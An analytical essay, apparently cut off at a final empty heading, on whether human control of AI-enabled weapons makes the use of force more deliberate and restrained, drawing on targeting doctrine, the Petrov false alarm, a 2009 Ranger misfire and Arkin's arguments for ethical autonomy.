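# Human control of AI-enabled weapons and the deliberate use of force

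## Ways a person can control a weapon

People control a weapon by deciding what it attacks, when it attacks and whether it stops. With a rifle, one person does all of this, sometimes within a second or two. With a guided missile, the work is divided among intelligence analysts, commanders, a crew and the missile's electronics. Artificial intelligence (AI) software can now take over parts of this work, such as picking vehicles out of video, ranking possible targets by importance and, in some weapons, choosing what to hit after launch.

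Governments and armed forces usually answer worries about AI-enabled weapons by promising that a person will stay in control. This promise often implies that a person's involvement makes the use of force more deliberate and more restrained. Deliberate here means that somebody sought evidence, weighed alternatives and had a real possibility of refusing, and restrained means that they used less force than was available, or none. Whether a person's involvement has these effects depends heavily on what the person does, and the word "control" covers very different jobs.

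McFarland, in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, distinguishes a narrow kind of control from a wide one. The narrow kind is direct control, such as assessing a possible target, aiming and pulling a trigger. The wide kind includes everything a state does to keep force within the law, such as reviewing new weapons, training troops, vetting targets and writing rules of engagement, which are the orders that say when troops may fire. Landmines can be subject to wide control with little direct control, since an army may lay them under strict rules and then leave them unwatched for a long time. Most of the argument about AI concerns direct control, but many decisions are made through the wide kind before anyone touches a trigger. *The human element in decisions about the use of force* (2020), an infographic on military decision-making, depicts the process as an iceberg,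 with only the deployed weapon above the water.

### One attack from detection to impact

Suppose a truck carrying a rocket launcher stops beside a farmhouse while a surveillance aircraft is overhead. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, the US Air Force's manual on choosing and attacking targets, divides this sort of attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Airmen call the sequence the "kill chain". A person or software may make decisions at each step.

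An analyst watching the video may spot the truck, or a program that flags vehicles may detect it first. Commanders have already shaped this step by deciding where to point the sensors and what to search for. If the truck goes undetected, the people who would have judged it never see it.

The fix step establishes what the truck is and exactly where it is. The manual describes three levels of identification. The first classifies the object as friendly, hostile or neutral, the second identifies its type, and the third determines intent where possible, for example from how the object moves in relation to friendly troops. Software may be able to match the outline of a rocket launcher, but correctly identifying the type doesn't establish whether the driver means to fire it or has abandoned it.

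Next, sensors have to keep the truck in view. If they lose it, the crew may have to find or identify it again. Errors can also enter unnoticed at this step. For example, when a tracking program switches by mistake to another truck on the same road, it labels that truck "hostile" too.

Most of what a layperson would call the decision happens in the target step. Staff choose a weapon and the effect they want, estimate the harm to people and buildings nearby, and check the rules of engagement, the law of war and the list of places that nobody may strike. If anyone has asked who lives in the farmhouse, the answer is considered here. Staff then obtain approval, which may come from a commander in an operations centre whom the person firing has never met. The US Air Force notes that this can be the longest of the six steps because it has so many requirements.

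In the engage step, the staff confirm that the target is hostile and send the order, and an operator fires. There may still be a decision to make between launch and impact. A crew can steer some missiles away if a child comes into view, but McFarland points out that others cannot be guided in flight. A missile with its own seeker (a sensor in the nose, with software to interpret its data) may select the final target. In the assess step, someone reviews the result and recommends whether to attack again, which begins a new decision about force.

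These steps can overlap or run in reverse order. According to the manual, an armed remotely piloted aircraft may find and fix a target almost at once, since it carries both the camera and the missile, and may then complete the target and engage steps without lengthy coordination and approval. So the number of separate checks on a target depends partly on the equipment.

### Planned and unplanned attacks

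How long those steps take depends on when the target is found. In military usage, deliberate targeting means attacks planned in advance against targets already on a list, and dynamic targeting means attacks on targets found too late for that process. "Deliberate" here refers only to the advance planning, so a deliberate attack can still be careless.

US air planners normally work on deliberate targets 72 to 96 hours ahead. They produce air tasking orders, each of which assigns aircraft to missions for a set period, usually 24 hours. They typically have about five orders in progress at once: one being assessed, one being carried out and three at earlier stages. A truck that parks at the same farmhouse every night can go through this process. If it instead appears at noon and may leave ten minutes later, it becomes a dynamic target, and the US Air Force says the whole process may have to finish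 in minutes. Staff then carry out in parallel steps that they would otherwise take in order.

The manual says that the two processes differ in timing, not in the substance of the steps. The checklist is the same for both, but it is less clear that the thinking is. *The human element in decisions about the use of force* says more cautiously that extra time "may allow for more rigorous analysis", and the manual warns that people caught up in the daily rhythm can lose sight of their objectives and fall into "blind target servicing". The US Air Force issued a new edition on 1 May 2026. According to its *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026), the new edition adds requirements on reducing civilian harm and stresses that dynamic targeting is a process rather than a type of mission.

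Planned and dynamic strikes also differ in who decides. In a planned strike, the authority to fire normally passes to the crew, although other people chose the target days earlier. In a dynamic strike, the crew may have found the target themselves but still need a controller's clearance to attack it. In both cases, the person who fires makes only part of the decision. Troops who meet an enemy face to face, or who defend themselves against an incoming missile, may have no targeting process.

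### In, on and off the loop

Discussions of human control rely on a metaphor from engineering, in which a person stands somewhere in relation to a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early call for a ban on autonomous weapons, sorted robotic weapons into three groups on this basis, and DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, still uses much the same scheme. Stated in terms of a single attack, the meanings are these:

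- Human in the loop: the weapon cannot attack until a person approves that attack.
- Human on the loop: the weapon attacks unless a supervising person stops it.
- Human off the loop: no person approves or supervises individual attacks after activation.

The difference between having a human in the loop and having one on the loop is what the weapon does when the human does nothing. If the officer responsible for the truck is distracted, unsure or cut off by a failed radio link, a weapon with a human in the loop doesn't fire, but one with a human on the loop does.

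The boundaries between these categories are not firm. Human Rights Watch counted some supervised weapons as effectively out of the loop because the supervision was so limited. Official terms also do not match the loop categories exactly. Human Rights Watch's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) paired "in the loop" with the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons, which it described as engaging specific targets, or types of targets, that a human operator has selected. But selecting a type of target is much less specific than approving an attack. An operator who selects rocket launchers as a target type, for example, has not approved a strike on a particular launcher next to a house.

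### Five arrangements for the same attack

The truck could meet its end under any of five arrangements. The table gives the simplest version of each; real forces mix them.

| Arrangement | Who or what identifies the truck | What sets off the attack | If the person does nothing | Position of the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-board crew | The crew, often with help from analysts | A crew member fires | No attack | In the loop |
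| Remote crew | The crew, through a video and data link | A crew member fires over the link | No attack | In the loop |
| Person approving software's nominations | Software, subject to a person's check | The person approves and a weapon follows | No attack | In the loop |
| Supervisor with a veto | Software | Software, after any time allowed for objection | The attack goes ahead | On the loop |
| Weapon that chooses after launch | Software in the weapon | The weapon's sensors match something to a target description | The attack goes ahead | Off the loop |

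An on-board crew sits inside the aircraft, ship or vehicle that carries the weapon. They are in danger themselves, and they may have to leave when fuel runs low or they come under fire. They do not necessarily see the target with their own eyes. A pilot at altitude may look at a truck through a camera pod and a small screen, much as a remote operator does.

In remote operation, a person controls the weapon over a data link, usually from out of danger. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, stresses that an interface mediates the operator's whole sensory connection with the machine. The operator therefore misses anything the camera, link and display leave out. But a remote crew may be able to watch a possible target for hours and ask a colleague for a second opinion.

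A person who approves targets nominated by software is using a decision-support system, which proposes, ranks or describes targets for the people who decide whether to attack. Such a system might combine the picture of the truck with earlier sightings and intercepted calls, place the truck on a list, attach coordinates and suggest a weapon. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, from the London defence institute RUSI, describes two versions already in use. American forces use Palantir's Maven Smart System to host and manage their targeting work and to automate some of it. Israeli forces "bank" targets before a conflict, in databases that use AI to track and update thousands of entries.

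Because a decision-support system does not fire weapons, Puscas says that a weapon system is not autonomous as such if its software detects a target and leaves the choice to an operator, though some of its functions are autonomous. The software still changes the human role. The person approving a target starts with the software's identification of an object, such as a rocket launcher, and looks for reasons to accept or reject it. They may see a summary of the evidence instead of the video. They can remove wrong entries from the list but cannot easily notice what the software left out.

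Scale is a large part of the appeal of AI-enabled weapons. RUSI cites reports of nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours of the American and Israeli attack on Iran in February 2026, or about one every 48 seconds. That rate does not measure the time spent on each target, because many people worked at once and the strikes relied on data going back decades.

A person can also supervise a weapon with the power to veto its attacks. The software notifies the supervisor that it will attack a truck, and attacks unless the supervisor objects. This arrangement suits defences against incoming missiles and shells, because asking for permission could take longer than the missile's flight. Used against a parked truck, it lets the weapon attack without a person's consent even though there might have been time to ask for it.

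In the last arrangement, a commander can launch the weapon before anyone knows that the target exists. For example, the commander might send a loitering munition (a small aircraft that circles while it searches, and destroys itself in the attack) over an area of countryside for two hours, with software set to recognise rocket launchers. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) say the core problem with autonomous weapons is that the surroundings trigger the attack, so the user does not know or choose the specific target, time or place. A weapon under a supervisor's veto is also autonomous in the usual sense, since it selects and attacks targets without further human action, but the supervisor can still interrupt it.

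People have to exercise most of their control over such a weapon before launch. Boulanin and colleagues group the available measures into three types. The first restricts the weapon itself, by limiting its target types, area and hours of operation, or by building in a way to switch it off. The second restricts the surroundings, by using the weapon only where there are no civilians. The third lets a person supervise the weapon and intervene. Without the third, control depends entirely on how well the commander predicted what would be in the target area, and that prediction can miss people who arrive after launch, such as a family that reaches a farmhouse an hour later.

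### Two senses of "on board"

"Should control be on board or remote?" can mean two things. One is whether the people should sit in the aircraft or at a distance. The other is whether the decision should rest with people connected to the weapon by a data link or with software on board the weapon, which finds, selects or tracks targets without needing a link.

Remote control and autonomy may well affect the use of force differently. Moving a crew from the cockpit to a ground station removes them from danger and changes what they can perceive, but a person still decides whether to fire. If the weapon makes that decision instead, no person is involved at that moment, and the weapon can carry on when the enemy jams the link. Evidence that remote crews fire more readily than pilots, if it existed, would therefore not show that software is worse still, nor would evidence that they show more restraint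 prove that keeping them in charge of every shot is better than using a well-restricted autonomous weapon.

The same weapon can have a human in the loop or out of it, depending on what "the loop" refers to. *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a Principles into Practice training card produced with the British defence ministry's research laboratory, uses the example of AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile in service since 1991. A pilot detects a moving object on the aircraft's radar, decides by various means that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a set volume of space, turns on its own radar, finds the object and calculates how to hit it. According to the card, a human is in the loop if the loop is the decision to launch, but out of it if the loop is the guidance to the target.

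An investigator could accurately be told that "a human was in the loop" for any of these shots, though the quality of the decision could vary widely. The pilot chose a radar track, but if a second aircraft had strayed into that volume of space, the missile's radar may have determined which of the two it hit. The pilot may have had a controller's confirmation and a clear radio identification, or just a symbol that software had already coloured red. The decision may have followed ten minutes of tracking, or only five seconds.

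For that reason the claim that human control makes force more deliberate or restrained is too broad to test as it stands. It becomes testable as a set of comparisons, each with the same target, the same rules and the same information as far as possible:

1. An on-board crew against a remote crew: what do danger, distance and the screen change?
2. A remote crew that finds its own targets against a person who approves software's nominations: does the approver still look for evidence and sometimes refuse?
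3. A person who must say yes against a supervisor who may say no: how often does the veto stop an attack that a request for approval would have stopped?
4. A remote operator against on-board targeting software working within limits that a commander set before launch: which is more likely to hold fire when the target is doubtful?

Each comparison needs separate answers for targets that can be found predictably, such as a truck that parks in the same place every night, and targets that can be struck only briefly, such as a truck that will be gone in ten minutes.

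## What makes a use of force deliberate or restrained

Comparing a pilot with a remote operator, or an approver with a supervisor, requires a way to tell who decided more deliberately and who used force with more restraint. Evidence of deliberateness isn't by itself evidence of restraint, because a person can think carefully and still choose a very large bomb. People often confuse the two because someone who thinks carefully may well use less force.

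### The parts of a deliberate decision

A decision to attack is deliberate to the extent that the people making it sought evidence, considered alternatives, weighed the consequences and could realistically have refused. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) sets similar conditions for meaningful human control. The commander or operator should know what is happening in the target area, notice changes since the planning stage, think actively, have enough time to consider the target and the likely harm, and have a quick way to call off the attack.

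People can feel certain without having looked for evidence, so it matters whether they looked. Sharkey draws on psychological research to argue that fast, automatic reasoning suppresses doubt and ignores missing information. Someone who expects to see fighters may watch people load muckrakes onto a truck and mistake the muckrakes for rifles. A man firing a gun may look hostile until the observer looks around and sees a wolf hunting the man's goats.

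An officer considering a strike on a truck could also wait, use a smaller weapon, block the road or leave the truck alone. Choosing from a list of targets is a much narrower decision. An officer who picks one truck out of ten has compared the trucks with each other, but may never have asked whether to attack any of them. Sharkey adds that if software ranks the list, an officer without enough time or attention may tend to accept the top entry.

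Weighing consequences means considering both what the attack would do and what would happen if the truck drove away. The law already requires part of this. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that attackers must compare the military advantage they expect with all the civilian harm they can reasonably foresee, including indirect harm.

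Whether a person can refuse is the hardest part to verify. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* lists what a supervisor needs in order to intervene: awareness of the situation, enough time, and a mechanism such as a communication link. Bode's *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (2025) notes that air-defence operators often have only a couple of seconds to decide. Even someone with all three may be unable to refuse in practice, for example if refusing would end their career or if a colleague would approve the strike instead. A useful test is whether the attack would have stopped if the evidence had pointed the other way. If it would have gone ahead regardless, the evidence and analysis had no effect on it.

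### Restraint, accuracy, lawfulness and accountability

Deliberateness describes how people reach a decision, while restraint describes how much of the available force they use. Both differ from accuracy, which depends on whether people identified the target correctly and whether the weapon hit it. People can judge carefully and still be wrong because the enemy disguised a rocket launcher as a hay lorry, or guess hastily and be accurate.

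A lawful attack need not be restrained, since an army may destroy a column of enemy tanks that it could have let go. Careful work also doesn't guarantee that an attack is lawful. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army temporarily requisitions to carry soldiers to the front. The vehicle can be a lawful target only while the army uses it that way. A crew that carefully confirms this use at nine o'clock may have no right to attack at noon if the owner has the vehicle back by then.

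Accountability means that somebody has to answer for the attack. An officer who signs every approval form without reading it can be fully accountable without being at all deliberate. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) distinguish three purposes that human control should serve: preventing weapon errors from harming civilians, giving courts somebody to hold criminally responsible, and ensuring that moral agents, not machines, make decisions about people's lives. An officer who doesn't read the forms may serve the second purpose but won't catch many errors. So accountability could be a good reason to keep a person in control even if that person made force no more deliberate.

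### Four invented cases

Suppose a commander spends two days considering an attack on an ammunition depot. Her staff watch who comes and goes, compare a raid with an air strike, and estimate how many soldiers and farm workers each would kill. Her legal adviser has stopped attacks before and could stop this one. She then orders a strike with the largest bombs she has. Her decision is deliberate but not restrained, so anyone who promises that human control will produce both qualities needs evidence for each.

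A gunner can show restraint with almost no deliberation. Suppose he has a figure in his sights for one second and doesn't fire because something about the way the figure moves bothers him. He doesn't look for further evidence and couldn't say what he weighed. His restraint may save a shepherd, or it may spare a fighter who kills somebody an hour later.

A target file could pass through five offices in a week and collect five signatures without anyone asking a question. If nobody in the chain has ever rejected a file, and the strike will go ahead whatever the last officer writes, the approval is slow but not deliberate, because no evidence in the file could have changed the result. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this sort of human control "perfunctory". The paperwork would look the same if all five officers had read the file closely and agreed because the evidence was overwhelming, so an outsider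 could easily confuse the two cases. The difference would show only when a file contained a good reason not to attack.

Suppose a naval staff spends weeks writing rules for a ship's defences. They study shipping routes and airline schedules, argue over borderline examples, and decide that the crew may fire at any object that approaches low and fast from a certain direction. When a missile appears, an officer fires within two seconds. Although the officer barely deliberated, the staff's deliberation shaped the shot. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, defends a similar arrangement for autonomous weapons, in which people deliberate ahead of time and record the results in an "advance control directive".

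Deliberation in advance covers only what the planners foresaw. If nobody on the staff considered that a small civilian aircraft in trouble might come in low and fast, then nobody has deliberated about shooting it down. Amoroso and Tamburrini make a similar objection to the Dutch government's view that control at the planning stage is enough. They accept that such control may have some use against targets that planners can locate in advance, but find it largely unhelpful against targets that appear unexpectedly. The ICRC holds that whoever activates an autonomous weapon must judge beforehand the lawfulness of every strike it might make, over the whole area and period of its use.

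The naval shot is therefore deliberate only as far as the rules fit the situation. The officer makes it more deliberate only if two seconds are enough to notice when the rules don't fit. Otherwise, the shot would have been just as deliberate if a machine had applied the same rules.

### How sure is sure enough

People are rarely certain about a target, however carefully they gather evidence, so they need an evidence threshold, meaning how probable it must be that the target is lawful and hostile before they fire. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, a paper on machine classification, Elkan (2001) derives such a threshold from how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be.

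Let p be the probability that the truck is hostile. Let W be the cost of wrongly firing and H the cost of wrongly holding fire, and suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Firing is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)W. Holding fire is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is pH. Firing has the lower expected cost when

(1 − p)W < pH

Adding pW to both sides gives W < p(W + H), and therefore

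p > W / (W + H)

If wrongly firing is nine times as bad as wrongly holding fire, then W = 9, H = 1 and the threshold is 0.9. A crew that is 80% sure should hold fire, because the expected harm is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 from firing and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 from holding fire. Elkan makes the same point with a bank that sensibly refuses a large credit card payment even though the payment is probably legitimate.

Now suppose the truck, if hostile, is about to launch rockets at a town. Wrongly holding fire becomes as bad as wrongly firing, so W and H are both 9 and the threshold drops to 0.5. At 80% the crew should now fire, since the expected harm is 7.2 from holding fire and 1.8 from firing. The crew is just as careful as before, and the evidence is the same. So if one group of operators fires more readily than another, the reason may be that waiting would do more harm, such as putting the group itself in danger,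 rather than that it is thinking less.

The law of war has no agreed number for how certain an attacker must be that a target is legitimate. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, trace this to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian "in case of doubt". The drafters left open how much doubt triggers the rule. Under Britain's military manual, the rule applies only to "substantial doubt" and does not override a commander's duty to protect troops. American forces in Afghanistan and Iraq required "reasonable certainty" that a target was legitimate, while a 2013 US policy for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields required "near certainty". Schmitt and Schauss reject a single fixed threshold because how much certainty is enough depends on the circumstances. This fits the formula, in which the threshold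 changes with W and H.

The formula can also permit a soldier to shoot somebody who is probably a civilian. If H rises to 27 while W stays at 9, the threshold falls to 0.25. Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, objects to balancing harms in this way for that reason. He argues that killing a person is morally worse than letting one die, and that soldiers must at least reasonably believe that someone is a combatant before intentionally killing them. The required certainty can be higher than this minimum but never lower. *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019), a reply to Haque, replaces reasonable belief with a preponderance of the evidence, which normally means more likely than not. That would put the minimum probability just above 0.5, whatever the value of H.

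There are other problems with applying the formula to the truck:

- **It offers only two choices.** A crew that can safely keep watching may do better to wait, even when p is already above the threshold.
- **It takes p as given.** Attackers have a legal duty to verify their targets. A crew that becomes 95% sure at a glance, when a second look would have cost nothing, has passed the threshold and neglected that duty.
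- **It treats a correct shot as free.** Destroying a hostile truck may still kill the family in the farmhouse. If a correct shot costs C, the threshold becomes W / (W + H − C), provided that C is less than H. With W = 9, H = 9 and C = 6, it rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Once C reaches H, no amount of certainty about the truck justifies firing.

Software that displays a probability doesn't remove these difficulties. Elkan shows that a probability calculated for one population can be badly wrong for another. Suppose a program learned from images in which half the trucks were rocket launchers, and it gives an image a 0.9 probability of showing a launcher, which is correct for that population. If only one truck in ten in the target area is a launcher, and nothing else differs, the correct probability for the same image is 0.5. The ICRC doubts that such judgments can be made numerically at all. It says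 that judging whether a civilian is taking part in the fighting depends on context and cannot be reduced to values coded into a weapon.

"More careful" can mean demanding more evidence or gathering and judging it better, and the formula is still useful for separating the two. A commander can set a high evidence threshold for software without making it any better at telling launchers from hay lorries.

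### What investigators can count

Nobody can observe deliberateness directly, so investigators rely on signs of it. Most of the signs in military records have innocent or misleading explanations.

| Measure | What a high figure may indicate | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on a target | People looked for evidence and thought about it | The file sat in a queue |
| Requests for information | The decision-maker had doubts | The first report was poor, or the person wanted only confirmation |
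| Refusals | The decision-maker could say no | The nominations were unusually bad |
| Aborted attacks | Somebody noticed a change in time | Bad weather, a technical fault or a failure of earlier checks |

A refusal rate, which looks like the best of these measures, means little without knowing how many nominations were wrong. Suppose two officers each review 1,000 targets and refuse 20. If the first officer's list contained 20 errors, he may have caught them all, but if the second's contained 200, she missed at least 180. Experimenters can measure the share of errors caught by planting known ones, which is much harder to do in a war. Aborted attacks are even weaker evidence because they show only the end of the process. *The human element in decisions about the use of force* notes that most participants in the debate want human control to mean more than a last-moment chance to abort.

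Civilian deaths per strike are closer to what most people care about, but they don't measure how carefully a force decides to strike. The figure can fall because a force switches to smaller bombs or starts fighting in a desert. It also leaves out enemy soldiers whom an attacker could have spared, so it captures only part of restraint. And it depends heavily on who does the counting. According to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal investigated more than 100 coalition air strikes in northern Iraq in 2016 and 2017. They found that one strike in five killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Some of the victims were near a legitimate target, but many appear to have died because flawed or outdated intelligence led the coalition to mistake civilians for fighters.

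Civilian deaths per strike can fall while total deaths rise, so the rate can mislead even when every death is counted correctly. Suppose a force carries out 100 strikes in a year and kills 50 civilians, or 0.5 per strike. The next year it repeats those 100 strikes with the same result and adds 300 strikes on more isolated targets, which kill 30 civilians. In that second year it kills 80 civilians in 400 strikes, or 0.2 per strike. Deaths per strike have fallen by 60%, even though total deaths have risen by 60% and the original strikes are no safer.

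This could happen if a new weapon or a faster approval process makes it easy to strike targets that commanders would once have left alone. Each decision might be as careful as before, or more so, while the force as a whole shows less restraint. But if the extra 300 strikes replaced an artillery bombardment that would have killed 200 people, the higher total would go with less civilian harm overall. Telling these cases apart requires the number of strikes, the number of deaths and a defensible estimate of what the force would otherwise have done.

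## The argument that a person restrains force

The case for keeping a person in control usually rests on four premises:

1. People can read context, feel reluctant to kill, refuse orders and fear blame.
2. They can use these capacities at the moment of attack.
3. When they do, less wrongful force results.
4. Software lacks these capacities.

If all four premises hold, taking the person out of the decision should lead to more wrongful force. But the first premise combines capacities that can fail separately. An officer may understand a situation correctly but be too afraid to say no, and a soldier who hates killing may mistake a shepherd for a fighter and shoot him.

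### Petrov and the five missiles

The best-known case of a person overruling a military machine involves a Soviet officer who controlled no weapons. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker south of Moscow where staff checked warnings from early-warning satellites. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), Soviet ground radars could detect warheads only once they rose above the horizon, which might leave leaders 15 minutes to respond. The satellites watched for the launches themselves and could extend the warning to perhaps 30 minutes, but the Soviet Union had brought them into service only that year.

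The false alarm came at a dangerous time. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing all 269 people aboard, and Soviet leaders worried that a coming NATO exercise was cover for an invasion.

A siren sounded and a red screen showed the word "launch". Within minutes the system had reported five American missiles. Petrov recalls in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that the computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". According to a 2004 profile in the Sun Journal, the emergency protocol, which he had written himself, required him to confirm the attack to his superiors immediately. They would then have had about 12 minutes to wake up, take in the information and decide on a counterattack.

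Petrov telephoned his superiors and reported a false alarm. He made up his mind less than five minutes after the alert began, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. No missiles arrived. Forden and colleagues think high clouds over a missile base in Montana reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors.

Over the years he gave several reasons for doubting the computer. He expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, so an attack with five made no sense to him. The alert had passed 28 or 29 automatic checks, and he found it suspicious that it had passed so cleanly. He knew that the system had flaws. Radar operators had also detected nothing, though the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015) notes that radar picked up missiles only well after a launch, so the lack of a radar detection in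 the first minutes was weak evidence. He also spoke of "a funny feeling in my gut". He was still not certain, and put the odds at 50-50.

The threshold formula, W / (W + H), helps show what Petrov added. Let W be the harm from confirming a false attack and H the harm from dismissing a real one. If W was larger than H, the threshold for confirming an attack was above 0.5, and an officer at even odds was right to report a false alarm. If Petrov had trusted the computer and taken its "highest" rating to mean 99%, dismissing the alert would have made sense only if confirming a false attack was at least 99 times as bad as dismissing a real one. By reading the context, he lowered the probability from near certainty to about a half. He used knowledge of American strategy and of the satellites' weaknesses that the computer's rating apparently left out.

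Petrov's case is much weaker evidence that reluctance and fear of blame restrain force. He told TIME in 2015 that he hadn't wanted to be responsible for starting a third world war. But in an Associated Press interview that the Los Angeles Times carried the same year, he said that he'd had no time to think about that and had simply needed to decide how reliable the computer was. Fear of blame, if anything, favoured confirming the attack. He told the BBC that if he had sent the warning up the chain of command, "nobody would have said a word against it". The army later reprimanded him over mistakes in his logbook. Whether fear of blame restrains people depends on what their institution blames them for, and passing on a machine's warning is often safer for a career.

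### What one case can show

Petrov's decision shows that a person can doubt a machine for good reasons, but not how often people do. He was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and he believed that his colleagues, "taught to give and obey orders", would have raised the alarm. If he was right, almost anyone else in his post would have done the same under the same rules, and having a person there would not have prevented a false alarm.

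The dismissal also doesn't prove good judgement. Neither superpower ever launched a nuclear attack on the other, so any officer who dismissed a warning of one was correct, and even an officer who dismissed every warning out of laziness would have been right each time.

It is also unclear whether Petrov prevented a war. The BBC says that Soviet retaliation would have been almost certain in the political climate of 1983. But Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general and expert on Russia's nuclear forces, told the Associated Press that the leadership would have waited for the radars to confirm an attack. Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, says the danger was a preliminary command, which would have prepared the chain of command for a launch order without launching any missiles. The alert had also gone automatically to the general staff, so Petrov was not the only barrier to a launch.

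American officers got through a similar scare in June 1980 without anyone defying instructions. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, their displays showed two incoming missiles, then none, then 200. The officers convened a threat assessment conference, reviewed the raw data from the warning sensors and found no launches. Investigators later blamed a single failed computer chip. People still made the judgement, but the procedure called for them to check the data behind the display. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) treats the episode as an example of how people, organisations and information interact, and warns that there are few such real-world cases to learn from. With so few cases, it would be rash to credit the restraint to human nature, because it may owe as much to the officers having a second source of data and permission to consult it.

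### Judgement under fire

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, describes a decision made under fire, in much worse conditions than Petrov's. In August 2009, Ramos's US Army Ranger platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. The men had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet and had taken casualties. Intercepted radio calls indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Ramos's snipers, looking through high-power scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire.

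They fired on the wrong location. A gunshot wounded one Ranger and a ricochet nearly blinded another. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own.

He nevertheless argues that handing such decisions to machines would be a mistake. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers infer which from behaviour and social cues. Software compares pixels with patterns it has learned; in his words, "AI computes; it does not judge". He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less clutter, but thinks they cannot replace people in close ground combat.

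The incident supports that conclusion only weakly. Ramos had experience, trusted subordinates and several sources of information, and presumably nobody in the platoon wanted to shoot a fellow Ranger. This reluctance did not stop the attack, because they believed they were firing at the enemy. Reluctance to kill certain people protects them only if the shooter knows who they are. The three reports also may not have been independent. If the snipers and machine gunners knew about the intercepts, they may have expected to see enemy fighters and interpreted ambiguous movement accordingly.

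Ramos himself says the outcome might have been different if software had combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions. So his account supports using software to challenge a person's judgement more than relying on that judgement alone. It also shows accountability working as it should, but after the shots were fired. His point about pixels describes how the software works and gives a reason to expect errors on a crowded street, but it doesn't establish how many errors there would be or whether tired soldiers would make fewer.

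The second premise assumes that a person always has a real decision to make, as Petrov and Ramos did. Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, warns that faster targeting could make human judgement "procedural rather than reflective". The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, a 2026 analysis of the war in Ukraine, describes a similar failure, in which armed forces keep a human in the loop in name while the number of targets exceeds what any operator can review. Even a wise and humane operator has no opportunity to exercise judgement under those conditions.

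### Fear, anger and revenge

People also bring feelings other than reluctance to the moment of attack. Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (around 2010) that these feelings cause much of the wrongful killing in war and that a machine need not have them. He claims only that robots could eventually behave better than soldiers do, not that they would behave perfectly.

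Arkin's first reason is that a robot doesn't have to protect itself. A soldier who can't tell whether a figure is holding a rifle or a broom may shoot because waiting could get him killed. A commander can accept the loss of a robot, so the robot can wait for a better look. Arkin adds that a machine can be free of fear, anger and frustration, and that it need not be prone to "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. This may well be what happened to Ramos's platoon. Arkin also expects machines to have better sensors, to combine information faster, and to report violations by the soldiers around them.

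For evidence about soldiers, Arkin turns to a 2006 report from the US Surgeon General's Office on soldiers and marines serving in Iraq. About 10% said that they had mistreated noncombatants, which meant unnecessarily damaging property or hitting or kicking someone. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so as those with low levels, and troops who had lost a team member reported more ethical violations. Other answers were hardly more reassuring:

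| Response | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for unnecessarily damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced an ethical situation without knowing how to respond | 28% | 31% |

These figures are strong evidence against the assumption that soldiers are reliably humane, but weaker evidence about decisions to fire. The survey covered property damage, blows and attitudes, and it relied on what troops were willing to admit. Anger and mistreatment went together, but heavy combat may have caused both. The survey also did not measure how often angry soldiers held fire anyway, or how a machine would have performed in the same situations.

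Arkin's paper also offers evidence of the reluctance that defenders of human control have in mind. He cites US Army interviews with 400 men from the Second World War, which the army historian S. L. A. Marshall published in 1947. Only 15% had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80% had had the chance. A study of the Korean War found that half of F-86 fighter pilots never fired their guns. Historians have since questioned how Marshall arrived at his number, and soldiers may hold fire for many reasons, including fear and the lack of a clear target. Even if the figures are right, they describe reluctance to fire at the enemy. A soldier who rarely shoots at anyone will kill fewer civilians, but he may also fail to stop the people who are killing them. The third premise requires people to hold back specifically when force would be wrongful, and a low overall rate of fire doesn't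 show that they do.

The argument from self-preservation is limited in a different way, because protecting the operator doesn't require autonomy. A remote operator is usually out of danger too, and can accept the loss of the machine. So if fear for one's own life is the main problem, an armed force could fix it by moving the person out of danger while keeping them in the decision. But Arkin thinks that killing from a distance can numb the operator.

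### Killing without anger

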